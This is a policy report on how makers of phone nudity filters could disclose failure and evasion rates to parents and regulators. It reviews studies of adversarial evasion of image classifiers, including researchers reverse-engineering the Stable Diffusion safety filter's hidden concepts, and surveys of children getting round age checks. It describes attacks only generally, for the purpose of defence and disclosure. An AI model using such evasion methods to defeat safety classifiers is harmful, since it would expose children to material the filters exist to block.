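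By this reasoning, the most alarming result in the record, that white-box attacks succeed 99% of the time, is one of the safest to publish. It helps few people, because they would still need a copy of the model and the skill to attack it. Naming a simple edit that works is much more useful to an attacker, because a 13-year-old could try it within a minute without further instructions.

Shevlane and Dafoe also warn against assuming that the disclosure norms of computer security suit AI. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks and send the fix to users automatically, so publicity tends to help defenders. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing locks all over the world.

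A filter falls between these cases. Its maker can send out a new model, but the fix may be incomplete and won't reach every phone.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication worsens security in a significant fraction of AI cases. Their main examples are AI systems that people misuse, such as voice generators, rather than filters that people evade. They also deliberately leave out benefits other than security, which may include helping parents choose a better phone.

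The case for secrecy is weaker against skilled attackers, because they can examine the filter on their own phones. Huang, Zheng and colleagues conclude in their survey *Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems* (2026) that existing protections for models stored on phones are only partial. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites an earlier study in which 41% of apps that use machine learning left their models unprotected, and models could still be extracted from 66% of the apps that did protect them. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) describes a testing tool that found potential weaknesses to adversarial attacks in 47% of the commercial apps examined.

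These studies looked at apps in general, and Apple or Google may protect their filters better. Finding a "potential" weakness also doesn't show that an attack would succeed, and Huang and colleagues note that many published attacks depend on strong assumptions. Still, Skyld AI's researchers report that they fooled Google's phone filter, so makers can't rely on secrecy to stop experts.

Secrecy can also prevent people from correcting a filter. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) examined a filter that compared each generated image with 17 forbidden concepts. Its developers had published the code but stored the concepts as lists of numbers, so nobody could tell what they were. The researchers converted words from public lists into the same kind of numbers and found exact matches for 15 concepts and near-perfect matches for the other two.

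All 17 concerned sex or nudity. The filter ignored violence and gore, even in pictures of children. Without documentation, app developers who relied on it had no warning that they needed a second filter for violence. The secrecy also made wrongful blocks harder to understand. The filter blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers replaced him with Joe Biden.

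The developers told Rando and colleagues that they had hidden the concepts to limit users' exposure to explicit content. The researchers considered this a valid point but thought the disadvantages of hiding the concepts outweighed it. They called for open documentation and a public, regularly updated list of every filter's limitations and known vulnerabilities.

The evidence supports disclosing some facts more strongly than others. Stating that the filter covered only sexual content would have warned app developers and given attackers little they couldn't learn by trying a few violent images. Whether to name an edit that defeats a nudity filter is harder to decide, because doing so would warn parents but also show children how to get around the filter.

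Rando and colleagues also appeal to a principle from cryptography, that a system's security shouldn't depend on keeping its components secret. A cipher can follow this principle because its users still have a secret key, which they can change. A phone filter has no such key, so once an attacker has the weights, nothing secret is left to protect it. The principle gives makers a good reason to assume that experts will eventually obtain the model, but not a good reason to publish every successful edit.

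Neither paper measured how often publication led people to evade a filter, so a maker has to decide how much to publish without knowing how large that risk is.

### Publishing at three levels

A maker can publish how often its filter fails against a type of attack without naming that type. NIST's face tests set a precedent. Ngan and colleagues planned to name none of the attack types, partly so that developers wouldn't tune their algorithms to those attacks. After seeing the results, they named the types that several developers could detect well and published only the error rates for the others.

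The following scheme applies the same idea to filters. It is a proposal, not existing practice among phone makers.

| Level | Who can read it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Public record | Everyone | All twelve fields, with failure rates for each attack family and general descriptions of known weaknesses |
| Technical annex | Regulators, accredited laboratories and approved researchers | Exact edits and settings, results for each edit, details of the test pictures and evidence that the nudity stayed recognisable |
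| Delayed details | Annex readers at first, then everyone | The names of simple edits that defeat the filter, published after a fix or a fixed deadline |

Suppose one simple edit accounts for 300 of the 384 successes against the invented filter. The public record would immediately state that one simple edit gets past the filter 16% of the time, but only the annex would name the edit, so that another laboratory could repeat the test. If version 4.2 then cut those 300 successes to 40, the maker would name the edit publicly and give the new rate of 2%. It would also list the phones that can't install version 4.2, since their owners would still be exposed.

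The deadline has to apply even if the maker finds no fix, because otherwise a maker could keep a weakness secret indefinitely by never repairing it. Researchers often publish software flaws after about a month, and a limit of 180 days would give phones more time to update. The exact number is a judgement, and a maker might reasonably ask for longer if the edit is very easy and a fix is nearly ready.

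At the deadline, the maker could describe an unfixed weakness clearly enough for families to understand it, without giving the settings that exploit it. For example, "The filter often misses pictures with unusual colours" is a useful warning for parents. However, any warning that informs parents will also reach some of their children, and this one gives them a strong hint about how to evade the filter.

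Withholding an edit's name may achieve little when there are few edits to try. If an app offers 30 colour effects and each takes ten seconds to test, a child can try them all in five minutes. Children also share what works, so one discovery can spread through a school. Delaying disclosure is more useful for weaknesses that would take days to find or that depend on an unusual combination of edits.

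The annex could leak, and each additional reader makes that more likely. But limiting it to a few readers could shut out independent researchers, who have found many of the known weaknesses in filters. If the maker chose the readers, it could exclude its critics, so an outside body should approve the readers instead. The annex should leave out the model and any ready-made attack tool, because readers can check the reported rates on a phone without them.

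Most people would have to trust the public figures without seeing the annex. They could test their own phones, but a different result wouldn't necessarily prove the maker wrong, since the two tests might have used different edits. If a maker reports that simple edits succeed 20% of the time and an outside tester gets 45%, someone with access to both sets of edits has to work out why.

Makers also have a commercial reason to withhold test results. A company that reports a 23.2% miss rate under simple edits may look worse than a rival that advertises only "up to 95% accuracy", even if the company's filter is better. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers ask which publication decision they would want the whole field to adopt. A shared disclosure format would remove much of this disadvantage, but only if competing filter makers used it too.

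## What parents need and what they understand

Few parents will read a twelve-field record in a phone shop. They need a short extract with the facts that would change their decisions, worded so that they don't misread it. Surveys of families and tests of older parental controls help identify which facts to include. Much less is known about how parents interpret a filter's error rates, because the most relevant experiments were about medical risks and labels on other products.

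### The decisions a disclosure can inform

For a parent choosing a phone, which apps a filter checks can matter more than how accurate its classifier is. Suppose a child does most of their messaging in an app that the first phone's filter doesn't check. In the apps it does check, that filter misses 4% of unaltered explicit pictures. The second phone's filter misses 8% but checks every app. If the child receives 100 such pictures through that messaging app, the first phone displays all 100 and the second displays about eight.

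Parents must next choose which settings to use, and the names of those settings can mislead them. Liberato, Affinito and colleagues (2025), in *To Block Or Not To Block?*, tested website filters from six suppliers on a list of a million popular web domains. On a Netgear router, the supposedly stricter "Child" setting allowed access to a third of the domains that the "Adult" setting blocked. A TP-Link router had no ready-made categories, so parents had to enter up to 31 keywords themselves. The researchers asked ChatGPT to write the list, as a parent might. A disclosure should therefore give results for each setting under the name that parents see.

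How far parents should rely on the filter depends on the child. For a seven-year-old who only exchanges pictures with grandparents, the miss rate for unaltered pictures is the most useful figure. For a 14-year-old whose classmates edit pictures to get them past filters, the miss rate after simple edits is more useful.

Parents also need to know whether a test result still applies. Parent Zone's *More Tools, Less Control* reports that it was impossible to work out when any safety tool on the services it examined was last updated. It also found no consistent definitions of "parental controls" and similar terms.

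Finally, parents have to decide what to tell the child. That depends partly on whether the child is likely to try to get round the filter, and whether the parent would object.

### What families say about getting round age checks

The most detailed recent figures for British families are about age checks, which try to establish how old a user is, not about content filters. They come from *The Online Safety Act* (2026) by Internet Matters, a British online safety organisation that surveyed 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 and their parents in September and October 2025.

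When asked "How easy or difficult do you think it is to get past age verification?", 46% of the children said it was easy, 17% said it was difficult and 19% didn't know. These answers are opinions, and some of the children may never have tried to get past it.

About a third of respondents (32%) said they had got round an age restriction in the past two months. The most common methods were entering a false birth date (13%), using someone else's login (9%) and using someone else's device (8%).

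AVPA, the age-check industry's trade body, objects to the alarm over these figures. Its *Response to Internet Matters report* points out that the most common method was giving a false birth date. Internet Matters acknowledges that its questions covered some methods, including this one, that don't count as highly effective age checks. The objection is fair when assessing how well face scans or identity checks work, but it matters less for judging how willing children are to get round a restriction.

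The 32% figure doesn't predict how many children would defeat a nudity filter. A false birth date takes seconds to enter and can open a whole service, while an evasion attack has to work on each picture. But using someone else's device works as well against a filter as against an age check.

One mother's account is closer to an evasion attack. She caught her 12-year-old son drawing on a moustache with an eyebrow pencil, and the age check accepted him as 15. This is a single anecdote, but it shows a child can fool an image classifier without understanding how it works.

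The survey's design may have affected the children's answers. Parents answered first and then handed the survey to their children, some of whom may have worried that a parent would see what they admitted.

A quarter of the parents (26%) had allowed their child to get round an age check, including 17% who had actively helped. In the focus groups, parents said they did this when they knew the game or the audience and thought it was safe. A parent might switch off a nudity filter for similar reasons, for example if it blocked holiday photos, so the disclosure should explain what else stops working when the filter is off.

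Among children who didn't discuss their online activities with their parents, 37% had got round age restrictions, compared with 26% of those who discussed them. Talking may make children more cautious, but children who break rules may also avoid the subject.

The children who most need protection may be among the most likely to avoid it. Youth Endowment Fund's *Children, violence and vulnerability (2026)* surveyed nearly 10,000 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in England and Wales. It found broad support for age restrictions, but teenagers closest to violence said they would get around them. An average circumvention rate could therefore understate how often these teenagers get around restrictions.

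### What earlier tests told parents

Parents have had independent test results for other kinds of parental control for years. The European Commission funded three series of tests. In the first, a three-year study, 140 parents and teachers helped to test 26 tools (Collier, 2009, *Filtering improved*). According to *Vista proven an effective net filter by EC tests* (iTnews), every tool missed more than 20% of the harmful content in one of the Commission's rounds of testing. The second series, SIP-BENCH II, followed a 2009 tender and was meant to help parents choose tools (Stiftung Digitale Chancen, *SIP Benchmark*).

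The third, SIP-BENCH III, ran from December 2012 to February 2017. The European Commission's *Benchmarking of parental control tools for the online protection of children* (2017) describes four rounds of tests, with about 25 tools in each. The testers used 4,000 web pages, images, videos and other items, a third of them harmless. They chose harmless items on subjects close to the harmful ones, such as sex education and the history of genocide, because crude filters are most likely to block those. They stored copies on their own servers so that every tool was tested on the same content.

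The experts tested circumvention with 13 yes-or-no checks, such as whether a user could turn the tool off without a password or simply open another browser. In the last round, 17 of the 20 tools for computers and mobile devices scored 1 out of 4 for security, meaning "critical or severe issues". Their scores for filtering ranged from 1.5 to 2.5 out of 4. All the tools failed the testers' additional checks on user-generated content, such as social media posts.

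The programme's advisers opposed a single overall ranking because they thought it would mislead parents. In the third round, for example, McAfee All Access scored 3 out of 4 for ease of use but 0 for security, meaning a user could easily disable it. An average of the two scores would have hidden the fault that mattered most to a parent with a resourceful child.

The results went into a searchable website in six languages, which had 11,836 visits in January 2017. That was three times as many as four years earlier, but very few for a service meant for parents across the European Union. A filter's maker could reach far more parents by putting the summary on the phone's set-up screen.

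In August 2017, AV-TEST, a German laboratory that tests security software, reported its own comparisons of 13 Windows packages and the controls built into Windows and Mac computers, all set up for an imaginary seven-year-old (AV-TEST, 2017). The full test contained 7,300 unsuitable websites and 4,000 suitable ones. To earn a certificate, a product had to block at least 80% of the unsuitable sites and no more than 10% of the suitable ones, so a certified product could miss one unsuitable site in five.

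The two products that entered the certification test did much better than that. Kaspersky's blocked over 93% of unsuitable sites and wrongly blocked 6.3% of suitable ones, while Symantec's blocked over 97% and wrongly blocked 2.6%. Kaspersky's earned its certificate even though the testers got round it with a VPN. The certificate required protection against a child shutting down or uninstalling the software, so a parent who took it to mean that their child couldn't get round the filter would have been mistaken.

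The tests also showed why parents need the wrongful-block rate. According to AV-TEST's *16 Parental Control Apps for Android & Apple iOS* (2017), two phone apps achieved high blocking rates only by blocking well over 20% of suitable sites. AV-TEST (2015) had already warned that children who run into too many wrongful blocks become determined to get round the software, and it recommended fewer blocks for teenagers than for younger children. This advice is plausible and comes from experienced testers, but their tests did not measure how children react to the software.

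Such tests continue in a narrower form. On AV-TEST's *Parental control* page, the last comparison of several companies' products dates from December 2018. The later entries, up to 2024, are all tests of Kaspersky's product, and AV-TEST labels them as commissioned. AV-TEST's *Parental Test 2026* (2026) covers a late 2025 test of the same product.

To earn certification from AV-Comparatives, another testing organisation, a parental control product must block at least 95% of 1,000 addresses with adult content and none of 200 child-safe ones (AV-Comparatives, *Parental Control Certification 2026*, 2026). In 2024 the standard was 98%, with 100 child-safe addresses, according to a notice copied to an online forum (harlan4096, *Parental Control Certification 2024*, 2024). Comparing certificates from different years could therefore mislead parents.

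AV-Comparatives' *Parental Control Certification Test 2026* (2026) reports that four companies entered and two passed, and that only passes are published. A parent who can't find a product on the list can't tell whether it failed or never entered.

Tests of website filters offer precedents for a filter disclosure, including harmless test items that resemble harmful ones and separate scores for blocking and circumvention. These tests don't show how well a nudity classifier handles altered pictures.

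### Whether people understand counts and labels

Experts on risk often recommend counts such as "4 in 100" over percentages. The evidence for this is strongest when people have to combine several rates. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) gave students problems such as working out how likely a disease is after a positive test. The students reasoned correctly in 46% of cases when the problem used counts and 16% when it used probabilities.

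Parents face a similar problem when a filter blocks a picture. When explicit pictures are rare, most blocked pictures are harmless, as SafeToNet's published rates implied for HarmBlock. If one picture in 1,000 is explicit, about ten of every eleven pictures the invented filter blocks will be harmless. A parent who knows only that the filter catches 96% of explicit pictures could easily conclude that a blocked picture is almost certainly explicit, and wrongly accuse the child.

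Counts are not clearly easier to understand than percentages when people only need to read a single rate. Woloshin and Schwartz (2011), in *Communicating Data About the Benefits and Harms of Treatment*, showed 2,944 American adults tables about medicines in different formats. With percentages, 73% passed a comprehension test, compared with 68% for counts out of 1,000. Average scores were lowest for a format that switched between counts out of 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Given both experiments, the safest choice for a filter is to use counts out of 100 throughout, which readers can also treat as percentages.

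Research on labels suggests that a standard layout helps. In *Standardizing Privacy Notices* (2010), Kelley and colleagues tested several formats for privacy policies on 764 people, who generally found information faster and more accurately in standardised formats than in ordinary policies. In *Which Privacy and Security Attributes Most Impact Consumers' Risk Perception and Willingness to Purchase IoT Devices?* (2021), Emami-Naeini and colleagues studied how 1,371 participants responded to labels for internet-connected devices. Participants generally recognised which statements signalled more risk, but their willingness to buy the device didn't always match the risk they perceived.

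Labels have worked less well in real use. Zhang and colleagues (2022) interviewed 24 iPhone users for *How Usable Are iOS App Privacy Labels?* and found that unfamiliar terms and a confusing structure led to misunderstandings. The labels also didn't connect clearly to the settings people could change. App developers fill in these labels themselves, and Li, Reiman and colleagues (2022) found in *Understanding Challenges for Developers to Create Accurate Privacy Nutrition Labels* that developers misunderstood some of what Apple was asking. So a clear label can still be wrong, which is a reason for someone other than the maker to check the figures.

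None of these experiments tested how parents interpret a content filter's failure rates. Parents may read a summary about their own child more carefully than volunteers read a table about a medicine, or they may skim it while hurrying to set up a phone.

### False reassurance

A filter gives false reassurance when parents supervise or warn their child less than they would if they knew how often it failed. The resulting harm could offset part of the filter's benefit. For example, a parent might let a child message strangers because they believe the phone "blocks nudity", even though the filter doesn't check the app the child uses.

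*Do parental control tools fulfil family expectations for child protection?* (Stoilova, Bulger and Livingstone, 2023) reviews evidence on the contexts and outcomes of using these tools. Its question is broader than whether the tools falsely reassure parents. Measuring false reassurance requires comparing what parents believe about a filter, and what they do because of it, with how the filter performs.

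A maker could test its summary before publishing it by showing one randomly chosen group of parents the summary and another the usual advertising. It would then ask both groups whether the filter would check a picture in a named app, how many of 100 edited pictures would get through, and whether they would still talk to their child about unwanted pictures. If 75% of the summary group and 60% of the advertising group answered a question correctly, about 150 parents in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

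The trial should also check whether parents become too alarmed. A parent who learns that 23 out of 100 edited pictures get through might decide the filter is useless and switch it off. The child would then lose a filter that catches 96 out of 100 unaltered pictures.

### A summary for the invented filter

The following summary is for the fictional filter in the worked example, and its figures come from that record.

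> **Example Filter 4.1 on the Example Phone 2**
>
> This filter looks for nudity in the camera, the photo gallery and the phone's own messaging app. It does not check other apps or the web. We have no test results for video.
>
> Out of every 100 explicit pictures in the test:
>
> - about 4 got through unaltered
> - about 23 got through after simple edits, including those 4
> - about 52 got through when testers had up to 1,000 tries per picture
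>
> Experts with a copy of the filter's software got almost every picture through.
>
> The filter also blocks about 1 in every 100 harmless pictures, and a larger share of beach and sports pictures. A blocked picture does not mean your child has done something wrong.
>
> **If something gets through**
>
> Thank your child for telling you. Don't forward the picture or take a screenshot. Note who sent it and report them in the app. If the picture shows someone under 18, or if anyone is threatening your child or asking for pictures, contact the police. You can tell us what the filter missed without sending us the picture.
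>
> A university laboratory ran the test in November 2026. We paid for it but could not stop publication. The results apply only to version 4.1 on this phone.

### Why the summary uses these words

The apps come before the numbers so that a parent who reads only the first paragraph still learns where the filter does nothing. "Any other app" is safer than a list of apps the filter doesn't check, since parents might assume that it covers every app missing from the list. A maker could name the most popular unchecked apps as examples.

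The summary never calls the filter "96% effective". That figure is correct for unaltered pictures in the covered apps, but parents might apply it to the whole phone. If half of the explicit pictures a child receives come through other apps, the filter catches only 48 out of 100, even if nobody alters any of them.

Without the phrase "including those 4", some parents would add 4 and 23 and wrongly conclude that 27 pictures get through. The summary leaves out the 20% attack success rate to prevent the same kind of mistake.

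The lines about repeated tries and experts are there because groomers and other adults may also want to defeat the filter. A parent can't do much about an expert, but without that line the 52 would look like the worst case. The trial could test whether parents find these lines useful or merely frightening.

The sentence about blocked pictures is there because about ten of every eleven blocked pictures in the calculation were harmless. It is also meant to keep children talking to their parents, since a child whose parent has wrongly accused them over a beach photo has less reason to report a picture that really is upsetting.

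The instructions begin with "Thank your child for telling you" because parents may react with anger, and with a private filter the child is often the only person who knows that something got through. They advise against screenshots so that a frightened parent doesn't make or spread copies of what may be an illegal image. A maker should have child-protection specialists check this part and add the right contacts for each country.

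The child may also read the summary, so it states how often simple edits work but doesn't name them, describe their effect on a picture or give an example. It also leaves out that the filter misses drawings more often than photographs, a weakness listed in the full public record. There is a case for including this, since parents of a child who draws or reads comics might want to know it. A warning about drawings tells a child which material to look for, whereas a warning about a particular edit would let them disguise any picture they already had.

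Without the phrase "simple edits", parents would see only the figure of 4 in 100, which is far too reassuring if their child's classmates edit pictures. A child could learn even from this phrase that editing can work, but a curious teenager would probably guess that edits were worth trying anyway.

Parents can be open about the filter's limits without discussing how to exploit them. They might say, "The filter will miss some things. If you see something that upsets you, tell me, and you won't be in trouble, even if you were trying to get round it." Without that assurance, a child who has defeated the filter and then seen something frightening may keep quiet to avoid punishment.

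## What regulators need and what the law asks for

A regulator can demand the evidence behind a filter's published failure rates, which parents have to take on trust. The UK government has promised a law on phone filters, but ministers have used the word "impossible" in setting out its aim, a standard no classifier can meet. Existing rules in the UK, the EU, Australia and the US touch on accuracy or evasion but don't require phone makers to publish how often people get past their filters.

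### The UK's route to a promised law

In late November 2025, technology minister Kanishka Narayan said the government would "continue to build evidence" on how well device-level controls work, according to Parallel Parliament's *Mobile Phones* (2025). In December the government published an action plan on violence against women and girls. According to Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026), the record of a later debate, the ambition was to make the UK the first country where it is impossible for children to take, share or view nude images online.

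On 8 June 2026, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, gave Apple and Google three months to block nudity across the whole device by default, with an age check as the only way to switch the blocking off. The UK government's *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images* threatened legislation and fines if they didn't comply, and possibly criminal liability for executives. The plan covered phones and tablets already in use as well as new ones.

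The public could see little of the evidence behind this demand. *Scanning the Screen*, a policy analysis from June, points out that a consultation had just asked whether sending nude images should be age-restricted, but that the government had released only the answers to questions about a minimum age for social media.

On 8 September Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, told MPs that Apple and Google had made "significant commitments", including some progress towards blocking nude images instead of blurring them. She said this was not enough and promised an Act of Parliament requiring major technology companies to build protections into devices. She also promised to require apps that children use to stop them from accessing or sharing nudity. She gave no date, and said the government would reconsider whether it needed the device law if companies built the protections first.

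The UK Government set out three principles for the law. Phones must block nude images in every feature, including the camera and third-party apps. The filter must be on by default. Only an adult who passes a "robust" age check should be able to take, view or send such images.

By early December 2026, there was no sign of a published bill or a consultation on the device law. The Ministry of Justice's *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse* (2026) opened a related inquiry on 2 December, but it concerns the humiliation and exploitation of women and girls through images, not filters on children's phones.

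### Why the law needs a number

The June announcement cites SafeToNet as proof that the change is "already achievable", and quotes its chairman, Richard Pursey, calling HarmBlock "tamperproof". By SafeToNet's own figures, HarmBlock's model misses about 7% of explicit pictures even when nobody is trying to fool it. If the law literally required a filter that let nothing through, the product ministers cite as an example would not comply.

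Every other filter would break the rule too, since no proof can cover all the ways of altering a picture. The rule therefore wouldn't help a regulator distinguish a filter that misses 1% of explicit pictures from one that misses 40%, and makers would have to guess how much effort would satisfy the regulator. The easiest way for them to get closer to "impossible" would be to lower the filter's threshold, which would block far more harmless pictures. The companies have already raised this problem with ministers, citing holiday photos and pictures sent to a doctor, according to The Next Web.

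Some of the government's promise can be absolute, because an inspector can answer yes or no to whether the filter runs in the camera and in third-party apps, whether it is on when a child first uses the phone, and whether the child can uninstall it. How well the filter detects harmful content has to be measured as a rate. The law could therefore be strict about where the filter runs and set limits on its measured failure rate there.

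Age checks bring errors of their own. Suppose 3 in 100 children get past the check and switch the filter off, and the filter misses 4 in 100 explicit pictures on the other children's phones. If all the children receive the same number of such pictures, the share that gets through is

0.03 + 0.97 × 0.04 ≈ 6.9%

A maker could halve its classifier's miss rate and still leave about 5% getting through.

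Nandy's offer to reconsider the law also needs an agreed numerical limit. Without one, if the companies said that a software update had solved the problem and ministers disagreed, neither could show the other to be wrong.

The number also needs a precise definition. Nandy told MPs that 91% of "these images" were self-generated by children, and Hansard marks the passage with a later correction. The government's press release says that 91% of *reports* contained self-generated content. One report can contain many images, so these are different claims. A limit on "failures" would be open to the same confusion unless the law specified whether it counted pictures, attempts or children.

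A published limit on the harmful pictures a filter may miss lets Parliament see the failures and tighten the rule. Any limit above zero seems to accept some harm, and Rachel de Souza, the Children's Commissioner for England, said in June that "One child seeing porn is one too many". But the pictures a filter misses get through whether or not the law mentions them. A maker might also do no better than the limit requires, so there is reason to publish each filter's actual miss rate as well as whether it passed.

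The Act may be the wrong place for the number, because attacks change faster than Parliament can amend a law. Ministers or a regulator could set it in secondary rules, but *Scanning the Screen* notes that such rules get much less debate. As a reasonable compromise, the Act could specify what makers must measure and publish, and the regulator could set the limits after public consultation.

### Where the main groups stand

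Wider coverage is not mainly a technology problem, since Apple and Google already have nudity classifiers and could run them in more places, but resisting evasion still is. The best published defences still fail against strong attacks or block many more harmless pictures. Ministers have nonetheless treated the remaining problem as one of will. Narayan told MPs in June, "It is, to me, not a technology problem," according to Parallel Parliament (2026).

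Child-safety groups support the plan. The Internet Watch Foundation's *On-device nudity detection has 'powerful role to play'* (2026) backs both detection and blocking on children's devices. The NSPCC, a children's charity, wants the government to act quickly. Barnardo's, another charity, said that good intentions need strong regulation and enforcement, and that children who share images need support rather than shame. Welsh Women's Aid asked for monitoring and effective sanctions. None of these groups called for published evasion rates in the statements the government released, but nobody can monitor a filter properly without those rates.

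Apple says it has shared plans with officials to strengthen Communication Safety. Google says it is pleased with the progress and stresses privacy and access to information.

Critics object to client-side scanning, in which software checks content on a person's own device. The messaging company Signal argues that the plan endangers everyone and would strengthen the market power of Apple, Google and Microsoft. The Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, warns that future governments would expand the system once it existed. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London called client-side scanning "the least evil approach", but said it still creates an infrastructure for scanning messages.

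When Lord Young, director of the Free Speech Union, raised the same worry in the House of Lords, the minister Baroness Lloyd replied that the measure concerned only nudity detection and that adults could switch it off after verifying their age (the exchange is on Parallel Parliament). Her reply addresses the present plan but not later ones. A regulator could partly address the worry by testing what else the filter blocks. For instance, testers could add thousands of protest photos, political posters and news pictures to the harmless set, and monitor the phone's internet traffic to see whether it sends out any of the filter's verdicts. Such tests can't prevent a future government from changing the law, but they could make it harder to expand the filter secretly.

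### What existing rules require

| Rule | Does it reach a phone's own filter? | What it asks about evasion | Must the maker publish evasion results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom's age-check criteria | No, though they could guide the check that unlocks it | Services must counter easy ways round the check | No |
| UK minimum standards for detection technology | No, though a classifier inside an app might qualify | Evidence that the technology withstands attacks | No, the evidence goes to Ofcom |
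| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Probably not | Resistance to evasion, and information about robustness | No duty to publish attack success rates |
| EU reporting of detection errors | No, it covers online services | Nothing specific | No |
| Australia's equipment code | It covers phones and operating systems | No numerical limit | No |
| US law on deceptive claims | Yes, if the maker advertises the filter in the US | Evidence for whatever the maker claims | No |

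**Age checks.** Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, wants the age checks that keep children off pornography to be technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair. Bristows' *The Safety Net* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that accuracy means how well a check works in laboratory conditions, and robustness means how well it works in unexpected or real-world ones. Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties* also tells services to counter circumvention methods that children can easily access and could reasonably be expected to use.

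This is a sensible threat model for a curious child, and a device law could adopt it. But it leaves out adults who groom children and people who make evasion tools. It also has no pass mark. PC Gamer's *UK regulators explain what highly effective age assurance* notes that the regulators' joint statement doesn't say how to assess the four criteria. Services must keep a written record of their approach, which is much less informative than a table of failure rates.

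**Detection technology.** The UK's closest precedent for a robustness rule concerns terrorism and child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can send a Technology Notice that requires a social media, messaging or search service to use accredited detection software. The UK government published *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* on 4 September 2026.

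Ofcom drafted the standards in May. In *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026), Ofcom defines adversarial attacks to include evasion attacks, and asks for technology that can "effectively respond to a wide range" of them. Assessors read the developer's evidence and give each answer 5 points if it is comprehensive, 1 if it has notable limitations and 0 if it is inadequate or misleading. They convert the total for each objective to a score out of 100.

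The draft requires a technology to score 80 for its performance figures but only 40 for the objective that includes evasion. If that objective had four questions, one comprehensive answer and three limited ones would earn 8 points out of 20, which is exactly the pass mark. The developer would still need 60 for robustness overall, but it could make up the difference with good evidence in other areas, such as secure development and recovery from faults.

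These marks measure the quality of the evidence, and the draft sets no maximum attack success rate. It requires only one performance figure, the wrongful-block rate (called the "false positive rate" in the draft). Developers must also show that their technology can detect the harmful content, but the miss rate is just one of several figures they might use.

The standards don't cover Apple's or Google's system-wide filters, because a phone's operating system can't receive a notice. A messaging app can, so a classifier that runs inside an app on the phone could in principle be accredited. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications presented to Parliament its Annual Report* (2026), no service had received a notice by the end of 2025, because the standards weren't yet in place.

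Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be accurate and robust, and to resist inputs designed to make them fail, including evasion attacks. Article 13 requires their instructions to state the accuracy and robustness found in testing, along with known circumstances that could reduce them. As written, this comes close to requiring a robustness disclosure.

However, a nudity filter on a child's phone probably isn't high-risk. The Act lists high-risk uses such as recruitment, exam monitoring and border control, and blocking nude pictures for a family isn't among them. A system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. Phones fall under one of the relevant product laws, but this rule covers only products that need an outside body's approval, and many phones don't need it. A filter that also estimated people's ages from their faces would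 need a separate analysis, since the Act has special rules on sorting people by physical features.

Even if Article 13 applied, it would require instructions only for "deployers", a term that excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A school that issued phones to pupils might then be entitled to the robustness figures, but a parent who bought the same phone would not.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to report on the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Temporary EU rules from 2021, which let messaging services scan for child abuse, went further by requiring the number and ratio of false positives. Those rules and their proposed replacement have had difficulty getting through the legislature, and in July 2026 the European Parliament revived a scanning bill it had rejected in March.

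Both the 2021 rules and Ofcom's draft single out false positives, which is understandable because a false positive could lead a company to report an innocent person. But evasion produces false negatives, which never appear in the filter's log of detections. A service could therefore report a false positive rate of zero even if people evaded its filter every day.

**Australia.** Australian law covers equipment as well as online services. Industry bodies draft codes, which become enforceable once the eSafety Commissioner registers them. The equipment code covers phones, tablets and their operating systems, and relies mainly on safety settings, parental tools and information for families. The code applies to the right companies, but a maker can provide a filter and explain how to turn it on without anyone measuring how often altered pictures get past it.

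In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against companies that deceive consumers. In December 2024 it brought a case against IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software. The FTC alleged, among other things, that IntelliVision lacked adequate evidence for its claim that a photo or video couldn't trick its anti-spoofing technology. The settlement bars IntelliVision from misrepresenting how well its software detects spoofing, and requires competent and reliable testing before the company makes claims about this.

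HMD says HarmBlock is something "children can't bypass", and Pursey similarly says it can't be "tricked". If a maker advertised a filter to American families in those words, the FTC could ask for the tests behind them. Under British advertising rules, companies are also expected to hold evidence for objective claims. But they can hold evidence without publishing it, and this kind of law doesn't require evidence from a company that makes no claims about evasion.

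UK data protection law could apply to the filter directly. *Scanning the Screen* cites a legal article arguing that a manufacturer can be processing people's data even if everything stays on the phone, since it often decides how and why the processing happens. Apple or Google could argue the opposite. The Information Commissioner's Office told Ofcom that a robust accuracy standard should help companies meet the law's fairness and accuracy principles. Neither principle requires companies to publish attack results.

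### What a regulator has to be able to check

In *Technology Notices to deal with terrorism content and/or CSEA content* (2024), Ofcom proposed that independent performance testing could supplement its audit of developers' evidence. By May 2026 it had decided not to make such tests compulsory, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). Developers can earn higher marks if their evidence is independently verified, but they can pass without independent verification.

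Ofcom also declined to make developers use a particular test set, partly because there would be "no straightforward way to know" whether they had run the tests honestly, without extra processing that improved the results. That is a good reason not to let developers run the tests themselves, but a weak argument against a common test set, because the regulator or a laboratory it appoints could run the tests instead.

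For phone filters, such a test would need pictures the makers haven't seen. Every filter would be tested on the same pictures, with the same edits and the same definition of nudity, so the results would be comparable, unlike the makers' own figures. The National Crime Agency, which investigates serious crime in the UK, told Ofcom that using the same datasets for every technology could help build trust. It also wanted each test's mix of harmful and harmless items disclosed. Google has pointed out that companies and countries define illegal content differently. Before testing filters, the regulator would have to decide how to classify swimwear, paintings and medical pictures.

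The regulator should test phones bought in ordinary shops, including cheap and old ones. Baroness Lloyd told the Lords that the government's plan applies to old phones, and that a parent handing one down would only have to reset it. But *Scanning the Screen* quotes a *New Scientist* article in which around 10% of devices worldwide lacked the version of iOS needed for Apple's warnings, and about 5% ran versions of Android too old for Google's. One respondent to Ofcom's consultation asked how accreditation would account for older devices on which detection works less well.

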